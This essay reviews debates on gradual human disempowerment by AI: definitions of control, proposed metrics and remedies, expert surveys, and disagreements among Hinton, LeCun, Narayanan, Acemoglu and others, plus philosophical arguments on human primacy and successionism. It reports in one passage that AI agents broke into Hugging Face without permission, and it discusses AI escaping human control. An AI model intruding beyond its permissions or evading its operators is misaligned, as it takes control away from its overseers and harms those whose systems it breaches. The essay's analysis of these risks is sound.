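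Conflict could even speed up humans' loss of influence. A government that fears unrest has a reason to buy AI surveillance, and one that fears a foreign rival has a reason to automate its army. Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising may strengthen those in power for decades. People who are growing richer may also see little reason to rebel.

Retired people are a better counterexample than the machine-breakers. Most have stopped working, they will not serve as soldiers, and many receive more from the state than they pay in. Yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, because retired people vote in large numbers. A group can evidently keep political influence after it has stopped being useful. But pensioners also have the support of people the state still needs: working children who love them and younger neighbours who expect to grow old. If the state needed nobody, elections would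 have to protect everyone without such support.

Much therefore depends on whether people act while they still have something to withhold. The handloom weavers appealed to Parliament while employers still needed them, but most of them could not vote. Workers in today's democracies can, though they would have to vote against a loss that many of them have not felt yet. Jedlička does not claim to know when they would start, and he allows that the gradual scenario could play out for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

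### Controlling AI and controlling what people care about

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) is about whether people could still get what they care about, such as reliable food and good friendships, while most writing on "loss of control" is about whether they could still stop or correct an AI system. The paper defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. It gives the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry even after a great harvest.

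It is possible to have one kind of control without the other. An airline passenger cannot fly the plane, but she chose to go to Lisbon and will almost certainly get there. Conversely, every landlord in a city could set rents with a program that does exactly what he wants, while the city as a whole has lost control of whether its residents can afford a home. In 2024 the American government sued RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, alleging that it helped landlords keep rents high.

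On this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues list what control requires, and a city that wants affordable housing needs all of it:

- It has to be able to set a target for rents, and to change the target later.
- It has to find out what tenants pay, decide what to do and act on the decision, over and over.
- It needs enough money, staff and legal power to deal with whatever gets in the way.
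- Its departments have to pursue goals that fit together.

AI far short of superintelligence could interfere with any of these. For instance, the city might depend on the landlords' software for its rent figures, or its planning department might use a system that rewards quick approvals of luxury flats. Making both systems perfectly obedient would leave the city no better off.

An airline passenger can trust the pilot because regulators inspect airlines, courts hear complaints and other airlines want her business. Her example suggests that people might also safely give up direct control over some AI systems. But if AI did the inspecting and judging too, people would have to rely on AI systems to check one another.

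A definition based on goals also has trouble with people whose goals change. Someone who comes to want only what an AI system offers her will always get what she wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) deals with this by holding the person's original goals fixed. It compares how well she could have done alone with how well she can expect to do with an AI adviser, judging both by what she wanted at the start:

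disempowerment = value she could attain alone − value she can expect with the adviser

If she could have reached 60 alone and expects to reach 50 with advice, the index is 10. The adviser cannot improve its result by persuading her to want less. But the index does not account for a change of mind that she would be glad of, and the paper leaves changes in people's goals to future work.

### Measuring the loss

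Measuring the influence of a whole society is harder still. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, how much popular culture it produces and how complicated laws have become. They admit they have nothing outside these systems to compare them with, so nobody knows what levels would be healthy.

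Several of the measures are also ambiguous. Laws were growing longer before AI began to draft them. A parliament might accept 95% of what its AI drafts because the members have stopped thinking, or because the drafts are good. Someone could test which it is by slipping in a few proposals that most members are known to oppose and counting how many pass.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds the same difficulty in armed forces, where people may give up control in steps so small that nobody notices until they have already lost their authority. The paper calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and for studies that follow it over time. Such studies would take years, and armies may buy new systems before the results are in.

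### Remedies and their weaknesses

Governments could require a person to approve important decisions, or forbid AI systems to own property. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to work mainly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs a company, the more it gains by evading the rule. A company could also technically comply with an approval requirement even if a tired reviewer approved everything. If only some countries adopted the rules, the strongest economies might end up in the countries where people had the least influence.

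Another proposal is to tax AI directly. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose adding a percentage tax to that bill. At a rate of 10%, $100 worth of tokens would bring the government $10. Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would check the token count. If they could not verify it from outside, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed, they would inspect the system itself.

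The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also collect money. But people could avoid it by running models on their own machines, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They also discuss the objections that the tax might discourage innovation and that the leading AI countries could block it. The tax would apply only to AI services for final consumers, so most of AI's work would escape it if AI companies mainly traded with one another. However, Irwin and colleagues designed it for an earlier stage, when people are still the main consumers.

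Irwin and colleagues give gradual disempowerment as one reason for the token tax, but a state funded by token taxes would depend on AI much as Kuwait depends on oil. They want governments to pass the tax before losing the incentive to care for their citizens. Passing it early would not settle who controls the money afterwards. A constitution could require the government to pay the money directly to citizens, which would leave officials less to bargain with, but people would still depend on courts and police to enforce the constitution.

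Other remedies try to give people more influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that AI output be understandable to people, and AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf. A delegate could keep up with negotiations too fast for any person. But its owner would have trouble telling whether it had bargained well, and richer people might have better delegates. More direct democracy would tie the state more closely to public opinion, which would also make it more exposed to anyone who uses AI to manipulate that opinion.

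Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that ordinary safeguards would only delay the loss of human control. Institutions, he says, focus their money and attention on visible crises, let AI handle more and more because people are slow, and gradually lose the staff who could have challenged it. A right to contest AI decisions is of little use once nobody has the expertise to contest them. In his simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery after 15 to 20 years without safeguards and after 25 to 35 years with them. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from observing any government, so they illustrate his argument but don't test it.

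He proposes making government less efficient on purpose. Only a large majority could change the budgets of institutions that prevent long-term problems. People would have to deliberate on the most important decisions themselves, because they lose the ability if they never use it. He would also limit corporate political speech so that companies could not turn profits into political power. In the United States, the Supreme Court has protected much of that speech since 2010.

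Slow government is a disadvantage in an emergency, and a country whose rivals decide faster would face constant pressure to make exceptions. A rule that requires deliberation also cannot guarantee that people deliberate well. Legislators with a month to consider a bill could spend it reading summaries that an AI system wrote for them.

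## Why do prominent thinkers disagree about the loss of human agency?

Deliberately slowing government is worthwhile only if people would otherwise lose control of important decisions. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) warned in December that "key decision-making across global society" could soon pass from humans to machines. Other writers expect AI to take decades to change most people's work. Even writers who agree about the technology disagree about whether people could stay in charge of it and whether anyone is choosing the outcome.

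### What experts have told pollsters

Elon University in North Carolina has run three surveys of technology experts relevant to human agency, the first with the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation.

| Published | Answers collected | People invited | People who answered at least one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | June to August 2022 | over 10,000 | 540 |
| 2025 | December 2024 to February 2025 | over 2,000 | 301 |
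| 2026 | December 2025 to February 2026 | over 4,000 | 386 |

Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* reports the results of a 2022 survey on whether, by 2035, designers would build AI systems so that people could "easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions in their own lives. Respondents could answer only yes or no, and 56% said no. Pew describes the other 44% as people who "hope or expect" that humans will be in control, so that figure mixes wishes with predictions.

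The question was also hard to interpret. One respondent, who posted his reply online as *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), pointed out that it could be about whether any such technology will exist or whether most technology will be like that. He expected it to exist but was not sure that people would use it. His example of a decision that people will not control was whether a credit agency lets them buy something expensive, but applicants did not control that decision when clerks made it either.

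*Being Human in 2035*, a report by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, describes a 2025 survey on how AI would affect twelve human traits by 2035. On "individual agency", the ability to act independently in the world, 44% of respondents expected more negative change than positive, and 29% expected the reverse. But on decision-making and problem-solving, 40% expected mostly positive change and 30% mostly negative. Both expectations could be right, since a driver who follows satellite navigation may choose better routes and still become less able to find her own way.

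A representative sample of American adults expected AI to do more harm than good to all twelve traits, while the experts expected this for nine, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems*. On individual agency, 49% of the adults expected more harm and 11% expected more good, Columbia Gorge News reported.

In the latest survey, 82% of the experts said AI would play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. Asked how much of human activity and decision-making AI would "influence, guide or control" by then, 56% said most or nearly all of it (Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*). That wording covers both a film recommendation, which influences a choice, and a system that refuses a loan, which controls one, so the result doesn't show how many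 experts expect AI to make the decisions. The 56% figure from 2023 came from a different question, so the match is a coincidence.

The experts were split almost evenly on how satisfied people would be with AI's influence over their lives: about 31% thought most people would be more satisfied than dissatisfied, 32% thought the opposite, and 33% expected an equal mixture. In their essays, they worried most about the loss of human agency, but many also predicted that people would accept AI's influence passively, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center.

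None of the expert surveys used a random sample, and this could easily have changed the results. People who are worried about a subject may well be more willing to answer a survey about it. If the 10,000 people invited in 2022 had been evenly divided, and 6% of the pessimists and 4.8% of the optimists had replied, pessimists would have outnumbered optimists 56% to 44% in the results. Invited experts could also pass the link on to people they knew. Pew warns that its results apply only to those who answered. A random sample of experts would remove this problem but still would not show who is right, since nobody has lived in a society in which AI makes most decisions.

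### How capable AI will become, and how soon

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. In 2023 he cut this to 5 to 20 years and left Google to speak freely about the danger. He has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, and in late 2026 he warned that the US Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

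One of Hinton's main reasons is that digital systems can share what they learn. A doctor who can read X-rays can pass the skill on only by explaining and demonstrating it, which takes years. A thousand copies of one AI model can each study different X-rays and then average the changes to their internal settings, so that every copy learns from all the X-rays.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects rapid progress because AI has begun to speed up research on AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, "is starting to happen across the industry". The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) had predicted that each leading AI company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within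 a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, with AI systems making up most of it.

Yann LeCun thinks most AI companies are building the wrong kind of machine. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was chief AI scientist at Meta until he left to start his own company. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

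LeCun argues that AI will have to learn from video and other sensory data because text contains too little information about how the world works. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that her eyes send her brain about two million bytes of data a second, for a total of roughly 10^14 bytes. That is about as much as all the text a large language model learns from, which would take a person more than a hundred thousand years to read. But children born blind learn to reason with far less data than sighted children receive, which counts against his argument.

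Recent AI results in mathematics and programming are also evidence against the prediction that language models would stop improving early. LeCun could answer that language models suit this work because people do it in written symbols, unlike boiler repair. He does not doubt that machines will eventually surpass people in every field.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slow change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products with them and getting people to adopt the products. Each happens at its own speed, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the methods improve quickly.

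They compare AI to electricity. In 1900, eighteen years after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and train their workers before they gained much from the new motors.

Narayanan qualified the "normal technology" view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He said the view is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes one from June on why AI has not replaced software engineers "and won't", and one from August on why AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

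If recursive self-improvement has begun, as Amodei says, Narayanan's condition may soon no longer hold. But METR's evaluators found that human researchers were still in control at Anthropic, so the company's systems do not yet improve themselves without people. The evidence on adoption is also mixed, since Claude "leads" about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, while most American firms do not report using AI.

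Each side can fit such figures into what it already believes. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that rival worldviews can "each seem tautological" to the people who hold them. They found it strange that many readers adopted their view because GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed them. They thought one product should not change anyone's mind about the next few decades.

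Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, says the fundamental question is whether AI is normal. That combines two questions, how quickly AI will spread and whether it will end up making the decisions. AI could spread as slowly as electricity and still end up making them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes this objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, saying that they infer from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually that AI is like earlier technologies, and therefore normal. Cars took decades to spread, but by then many people lived in suburbs where they needed one.

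### Whether more capable systems must end up deciding

Hinton often asks people to name a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one. The only good example he has found is a baby controlling its mother. In August 2025 he suggested that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would keep caring about people once it was smarter than they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption behind Hinton's question. They distinguish between what a system can do (capability) and how much it can change in the world (power). Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their claim that this distinction lets them "rebut the notion that human labor will be superfluous". For example, a program might plan a bank's investments better than any employee, but it cannot buy shares until the bank gives it an account.

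In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time directing and checking AI, much as a crane operator directs a machine far stronger than she is. They recommend keeping control through methods engineers already use, such as giving a system access only to what it needs, monitoring what it does and installing switches that shut it down.

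Unlike a crane, an AI agent can look for ways around its operator. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), an account of an AI conference, reports that the break-in made one AI company's leader much more worried that the companies would lose control. His reaction is easier to defend than that of readers who changed their minds after GPT-5, because the break-in was direct evidence about whether companies can limit what their agents do.

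Many of those who expect AI to end up making the decisions think people will hand them over without AI having to seize them, either because their competitors do, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, or because it is easier. Severin Field, a doctoral student who answered the 2026 survey, warned that humans could fall so far behind AI that they "lose via natural selection". An anonymous computer scientist expected each person to keep making "the myopic choice to rely on AI".

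Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, was much less worried when he answered the 2022 questions. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, he argues that people will be able to override most automated decisions, and that a company cannot sell a system that fails to improve people's lives. His argument about sales is a good one for products that people buy for themselves, but a bank buys the software that scores loan applicants, and the applicants have to live with the result. Christopher Savage, an expert on regulation, expected most AI systems to come from organisations that want to steer people's decisions.

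People may also have an override and not use it. Paul Jones, an information scientist, said in the same survey that people can change how a search engine works but hardly ever do, and that they trust it more each time they like the results.

Some readers doubt that the future Narayanan describes would leave people in control. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. Such an executive could still switch the system off, but if she could not tell a bad recommendation from a good one, she would have no more control than a manager who signs whatever her subordinates prepare.

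In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, the philosopher John Gray argues that some decisions are beyond any machine, however intelligent. He says people have to make a value judgement before they can call something a problem. One person may see legal assisted dying as respect for personal choice and another as contempt for vulnerable lives, and more computing power would not settle their disagreement.

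This is a good reason for people to keep making such decisions themselves, but it does not show that they will. If a hospital let a program allocate its intensive-care beds, the program would have to weigh an old patient's life against a young one's, even if no one at the hospital had discussed how to weigh them.

### Whether anyone is choosing the outcome

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argues that technology has no fixed direction. Companies can design machines that replace workers or machines that make workers better at their jobs. An electrician, for instance, might use AI to diagnose unusual faults that she would otherwise have to leave to a specialist.

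In a 2024 lecture, according to the Global Priorities Institute, Acemoglu called human agency a fundamental value that faces two related threats. Society increasingly rewards analytical skill and a college education above other talents, and developers build digital technology that sidelines people. He thinks each threat makes the other worse. Someone who values analytical intelligence above all else will find it natural to build a machine that has more of it and let the machine decide. Acemoglu blames this outlook for growing gaps in income, status and political voice between workers with and without degrees.

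Governments also influence the direction of technology, sometimes without meaning to. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. A company could therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine that was no better at the job. Restrepo later worked out what people would earn if AGI could do everything, whereas Acemoglu questions whether developers should aim for AGI.

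No single government makes the choice. Germany did help change the direction of energy technology by guaranteeing generous prices for solar power from 2000, which created a market for solar panels and helped make them cheap everywhere. Other countries then had their own reasons to buy them. But if one country paid to keep people in jobs that AI could do more cheaply, its companies might lose customers to competitors in countries that did not.

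Amodei also thinks that people can choose, but his proposals concern the speed of AI development. According to ANI, he wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. These measures would give people more time to prepare, and perhaps to change their minds, but the companies would still be working towards the same machines. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, came closer to Acemoglu's position in November 2026. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

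Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, focuses more on who has made the choices so far. She told the journalist Chris Hedges that government by machine, the subject of her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, developed largely by accident in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Today, she said, "a small number of men" who run huge corporations want to supplant democratic states and replace the public sphere with platforms they own.

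Lepore traces these men's ideas to the science fiction they read as boys and to the technocracy movement of the 1930s, whose members wanted scientists and engineers to run society without elections, politicians or money. The movement's leader in Canada was Joshua Haldeman, Elon Musk's grandfather. The family connection is weak evidence of influence, since Haldeman died when Musk was two, but Lepore's political argument does not depend on it. She argues that if a few owners are choosing how people will live with AI, the public could insist on overseeing them, and she thinks there is still time to do so.

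Thomas Gilbert, who runs the company Hortus AI, made a similar complaint in an essay for the 2025 survey. He wrote that the problem with AI is that the public "doesn't get to decide what's built" (Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III*).

David Vivancos, a Spanish technology executive, thinks the public has no such decision to make. In an essay for the 2026 survey, he called resistance to AI an "illusion of 'choice'", because even hermits will benefit from weather forecasts made with AI. He is probably right that a person can't opt out alone, just as someone who refuses to drive still lives in a country full of roads. But voters and officials decided where to put the roads. Narayanan had this kind of decision in mind when he told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that people have "a lot of collective agency" over how AI changes the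 professions, the economy and democracy.

### Who counts as "humans"

| Person | Claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Machines may soon become smarter than people and escape their control | AI systems can pool what they learn, and less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones |
| Dario Amodei | Companies and governments should control the pace of AI progress | AI has begun to speed up AI research |
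| Yann LeCun | Machines will surpass people eventually, and people will stay in charge | Language models learn too little about the world, and developers can build limits into better systems |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | AI will take decades to transform society, and people and organisations will keep control | Adoption is slow, and a capable system has only the power people give it |
| Daron Acemoglu | AI is sidelining people but could do the opposite | Companies and governments choose which machines to develop |
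| Jill Lepore | A few company owners are displacing democratic government | They own the platforms that public life now depends on |

Much of Acemoglu's apparent disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor arises because they are talking about different people. Suppose a program in a warehouse sets each packer's hours and pace. The owners chose the program and can switch it off, so humans remain in control, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But the packers, who are most of the people there, have to follow the program and so lose some of their agency, which is what worries Acemoglu.

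Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this description, since they expect AI to have the same kinds of drawbacks as earlier technologies, including inequality. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University made the general point in his answer to the 2022 survey, where he expected people in 2035 to ask which humans are in control and whether anyone will hold them accountable.

Hinton and LeCun both expect machines to become smarter than people, but they disagree about whether people could still control them, a question that no definition will settle. LeCun thinks they could, and proposes systems that can act only to achieve the goals people give them, within limits that developers build in. He compares the future users of these systems to managers whose staff are cleverer than they are. When Hinton suggested giving AI maternal instincts, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea.

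But Hinton says that nobody yet knows how to build such instincts, and he fears that developers may run out of time. LeCun expects developers to make AI safe as they build it, just as engineers made jet engines reliable through years of improvement. Evidence could eventually favour LeCun if more capable systems keep staying within their limits even in situations nobody has tested, or Hinton if they keep finding ways round those limits.

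Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton also hope for different futures. LeCun compares people to managers with a staff of AI systems, so people would still make the decisions. Hinton suggests building AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. A baby doesn't make the decisions, even if its mother arranges her whole day around it. If developers managed to build such machines, they would look after people's interests and decide how to do it.

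### Interests and backgrounds

Critics often say that people hold these views because they stand to gain from them. *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, an October 2026 opinion piece in ITWeb, argues that AI companies profit from making AI seem unstoppable. According to the piece, customers then hurry to adopt AI, questions about cost and evidence sound like resistance to progress, and the companies can offer to advise governments on how to regulate them.

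Amodei is an obvious target for this criticism, because a warning that AI is extremely powerful is also good advertising for a company that sells it. His colleague Jack Clark admits to the conflict of interest. In October 2026 he lectured economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok, and told readers of his newsletter that the world is in "the early stages of the singularity", meaning a period of extremely rapid change driven by AI. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes himself as both narrating what is happening in AI and helping to make it happen, and mentions his "own culpability". But a company that calls for slower progress may also lose sales and alarm its investors, so commercial interest does not clearly explain what Anthropic's leaders say.

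Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models and would benefit if investors lost faith in them. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their essay into a book, and Lepore has just published a book of her own. Hinton has retired from Google and has less money at stake, though people famous for a warning may find it hard to retract it.

Professional experience may explain the disagreement better than money does. AI researchers see models improve from month to month, while economists study technologies that took decades to raise productivity. Researchers also spend a lot of time with one another. Pariser estimates that the median age of the researchers and AI company staff at the conference he attended was about 30. He noticed "fear and dread bordering on panic" beneath the friendly atmosphere. They may have been frightening one another or reacting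 to something outsiders didn't know.

Researchers with similar backgrounds can reach opposite views on the danger of AI. Hinton warns that it could cause human extinction, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Yet they work in the same field and won the same prize for related work, and LeCun spent a year in Hinton's laboratory at the start of his career.

A speaker's interests matter most when others cannot check the claim. Few outsiders can check Anthropic's figure for Claude's share of its AI research, so readers have good reason to be cautious about it. LeCun's commercial interests matter less when judging his calculation about the four-year-old, because anyone can check it.

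## Does it matter whether humans are the central actors?

Someone who mainly wants people to be safe and happy could be content with the motherly machines that Geoffrey Hinton hopes for, but someone who thinks adults should run their own affairs would call them a defeat. People who disagree about this often confuse whether humans are important in the universe as a whole with whether people may put humans first even if they are not.

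### Importance in the universe

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane argues that the size of the universe has nothing to do with how much humans matter, although many people feel that humans cannot matter much in so large a universe. He distinguishes value from significance. Pain has negative value because it is bad in itself. Something is significant if it matters enough, compared with everything else in view, to deserve attention. A stain on a suit is always a small nuisance, but someone who has just witnessed a terrible accident would be wrong to fuss about it. Something's cosmic significance is how much attention it deserves when literally everything is in view.

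A huge universe therefore makes humans insignificant only if it contains many other things that matter. Kahane quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote, "The stars may be large but they cannot think or love." One person in agony among rows of fellow sufferers is easily lost in the crowd, but a person suffering alone matters just as much in a vast empty hall as in a cupboard. As far as anyone knows, the universe is like the empty hall.

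Nobody knows whether Earth has the only life in the universe. If it does, humans and other animals may be the only things anywhere that matter. Humans would then be immensely significant if their intelligence makes their lives more valuable than other animals' lives, and Kahane thinks nearly everyone accepts that it does. Their rarity would add to their value, as it does for the only surviving statue of its kind. If the universe is instead full of civilisations, humans are one species among many and matter much less.

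One objection is that lifeless things may have value too. If the Grand Canyon is valuable even when nobody looks at it, trillions of canyons on other planets might together be more valuable than humanity. Kahane finds this absurd. He thinks that a God who had to choose would obviously prefer a dull universe with living beings to one of magnificent canyons that nobody would ever see.

Humanity could be the central actor in the universe without any individual being important in it, because each person is one of about eight billion.

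Kahane does not discuss AI, but his argument applies to it. If machines feel nothing, they reduce human significance no more than the stars do, however much they achieve. If billions of them have experiences, humans are no longer alone, just as if astronomers had found aliens. Kahane also accepts that it is good for beings like humans to exist but not especially important that they be human. On his view, a world that machines inherited could keep much of what matters if the machines had rich inner lives and almost nothing if they had none, but no one has a reliable test for whether a machine has an inner life.

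Someone can also be significant in this sense without power. The sufferer in the empty hall deserves all the attention there is, even if they can't open the door.

### Putting humans first

Kahane was arguing partly against the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. Kahane replied that Williams confused where value comes from with how much of the universe one considers. Someone who thinks people invented mathematics can still use it to calculate the age of the universe. Similarly, someone who thinks all value comes from human attitudes can still ask how much humans matter in the universe as a whole.

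Williams's main point, about how people may treat their own kind, could stand even if he lost that argument. His opponents call the preference for humans speciesism, a term that the British psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970. *Science and Speciesism* quotes the definition from Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), which calls it "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species. Singer argued that equal suffering deserves equal weight. On his view, giving less weight to an animal's pain because of its species is like giving less weight to a person's pain because of their race, since neither species nor race makes pain hurt less. People now use the word in arguments about AI too. Elon Musk says that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a speciesist for worrying about what AI might do to humanity.

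Williams replied in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published posthumously in 2006. In his own summary, in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he says the critics mistakenly try "to project human attitudes onto the universe". People can favour humans without believing that the universe does. Humans are important to one another, and Williams thought this was reason enough. A father who spends his evenings helping his daughter with her homework does not have to think she is the most important child in the world.

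Williams saw two differences between this preference and racism. Racists seldom give race alone as their reason. They usually add false claims, such as that the people they despise are stupid or dishonest. "It's a human being" works as a reason without any such support. An outline of the essay, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, gives the example of a human trapped in a burning building, whom people want to help simply because it is a human. Williams also observed that oppressed groups can eventually speak for themselves and demand their share of power, but animals never will, so humans have to decide how to treat them.

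The reply about racists' reasons is not enough. A white supremacist might admit that he has no reason beyond preferring white people, and his honesty would hardly excuse him. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary and that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism. He also says that Williams relies on a disputed theory that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. On that theory, a sufficiently thorough racist might have no reason to change.

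A limited preference for humans is easier to defend. A father may pay for his own daughter's piano lessons and not for those of a stranger's child. But he must not let that child drown to avoid missing a lesson, and if he teaches at his daughter's school, he must not raise her exam marks. People could similarly give extra weight to human interests without ignoring everyone else's, but it is hard to say how much.

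Williams also imagined benevolent aliens far more experienced than humans at running peaceful societies. They propose to take charge on Earth and painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. He asked whether opponents of speciesism would want people to join the aliens on principle. He responded by asking, "Which side are you on?"

The aliens could easily be AI systems. But Williams's point about animals would not apply to them, because an AI system could ask for a share of power itself. It might ask only because its training data is full of people who did. If it really had interests of its own, though, people would be answering another party rather than deciding the matter among themselves.

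### Machines as children

Successionists, by contrast, think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence.

The idea of mechanical successors goes back at least to 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper. He observed that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants ever had, and concluded that humans were creating their own successors as rulers of the Earth. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people might live comfortably this way, since machines would need people to feed and repair them and would therefore treat people well.

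Then Butler changed direction and called for the immediate destruction of every machine. He said that if people thought this was impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, and Butler is a forerunner of the successionists because of what he predicted, though he did not recommend it. His reason for expecting machines to treat humans kindly would no longer hold if machines could maintain themselves.

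The roboticist Hans Moravec thought people should give future machines every advantage and step aside once people had nothing more to contribute. He called these machines humanity's "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form", in a passage quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, also compares AI to children whom parents guide and then let go.

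Sutton argued this more fully in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that nobody governs the whole world, so nobody can impose a single policy on AI; that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and will not stop when machines reach the human level; and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain the most resources and power over time. He concluded that power will pass to AI or to technologically enhanced people, and that humans can choose to be proud of their offspring or horrified by them.

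Narayanan and Kapoor deny the step from intelligence to power. Even if Sutton is right about all four steps, he has shown what will happen without showing that it is good. People still pay for hospitals to delay death, even though it is inevitable.

The comparison with children is meant to fill this gap, but it leaves out several differences. Parents will die anyway, so their children take places that would otherwise be empty, whereas AI systems would take places that other people's children expected to have. A couple can decide to have a child without asking the neighbours, but handing over the world affects everyone in it. Kulveit notes that most people want their own children to inherit the future, which leaves force or trickery as the main ways to bring succession about. He also thinks successionists defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then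 treat it as support for the succession that AI companies are likely to produce. A wiser humanity might choose to hand over power after long reflection, but that would be very different from losing it through competition between companies.

Some technology leaders expect AI to take over from humans, without clearly welcoming it. According to Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism*, Musk has said that in the long term AI will be in charge, "to be totally frank, not humans". In 2017 Sam Altman guessed that humans would either merge with machines or be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system.

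### Passengers in a very nice car

Dean Ball calls the expectation of such a handover the "silent consensus" and says he despises it. According to The Harvard Crimson, he told an audience at Harvard that people in the industry agree on it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In the essay based on his lecture, which OpenAI published in November 2026, he supposes that everything else goes well, and that the machines are kind and run companies and governments more wisely than people could. He argues that people would then be like passengers in a car nicer than any they can now imagine, with no control over where it is going, and that any work they still did would be a ritual or a game.

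Ball bases his case for human primacy on the past. He argues that humans came up out of the mud, discovered morality and law, and built a civilisation that now belongs to them. This case does not weaken each time AI gains a new ability. He thinks that defending primacy by saying AI lacks "genuine understanding" is a form of denial, because AI is already making progress on problems that people have failed to solve for decades or centuries. He adds that a citizen does not lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why she should lose it because a machine is cleverer.

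Standing and authority are different. A person has standing if others have to take her interests and opinions into account, and authority if the decision is hers. A hospital patient has standing with her doctors and can refuse an operation, but she does not set the hospital's budget.

Ball's example of the neighbour is a good argument for people having standing and keeping a vote. But citizens have equal votes, so the argument doesn't show that humans should have primacy or be the only voters. If a country ever admitted AI systems as citizens, the same argument would protect them from cleverer humans or machines.

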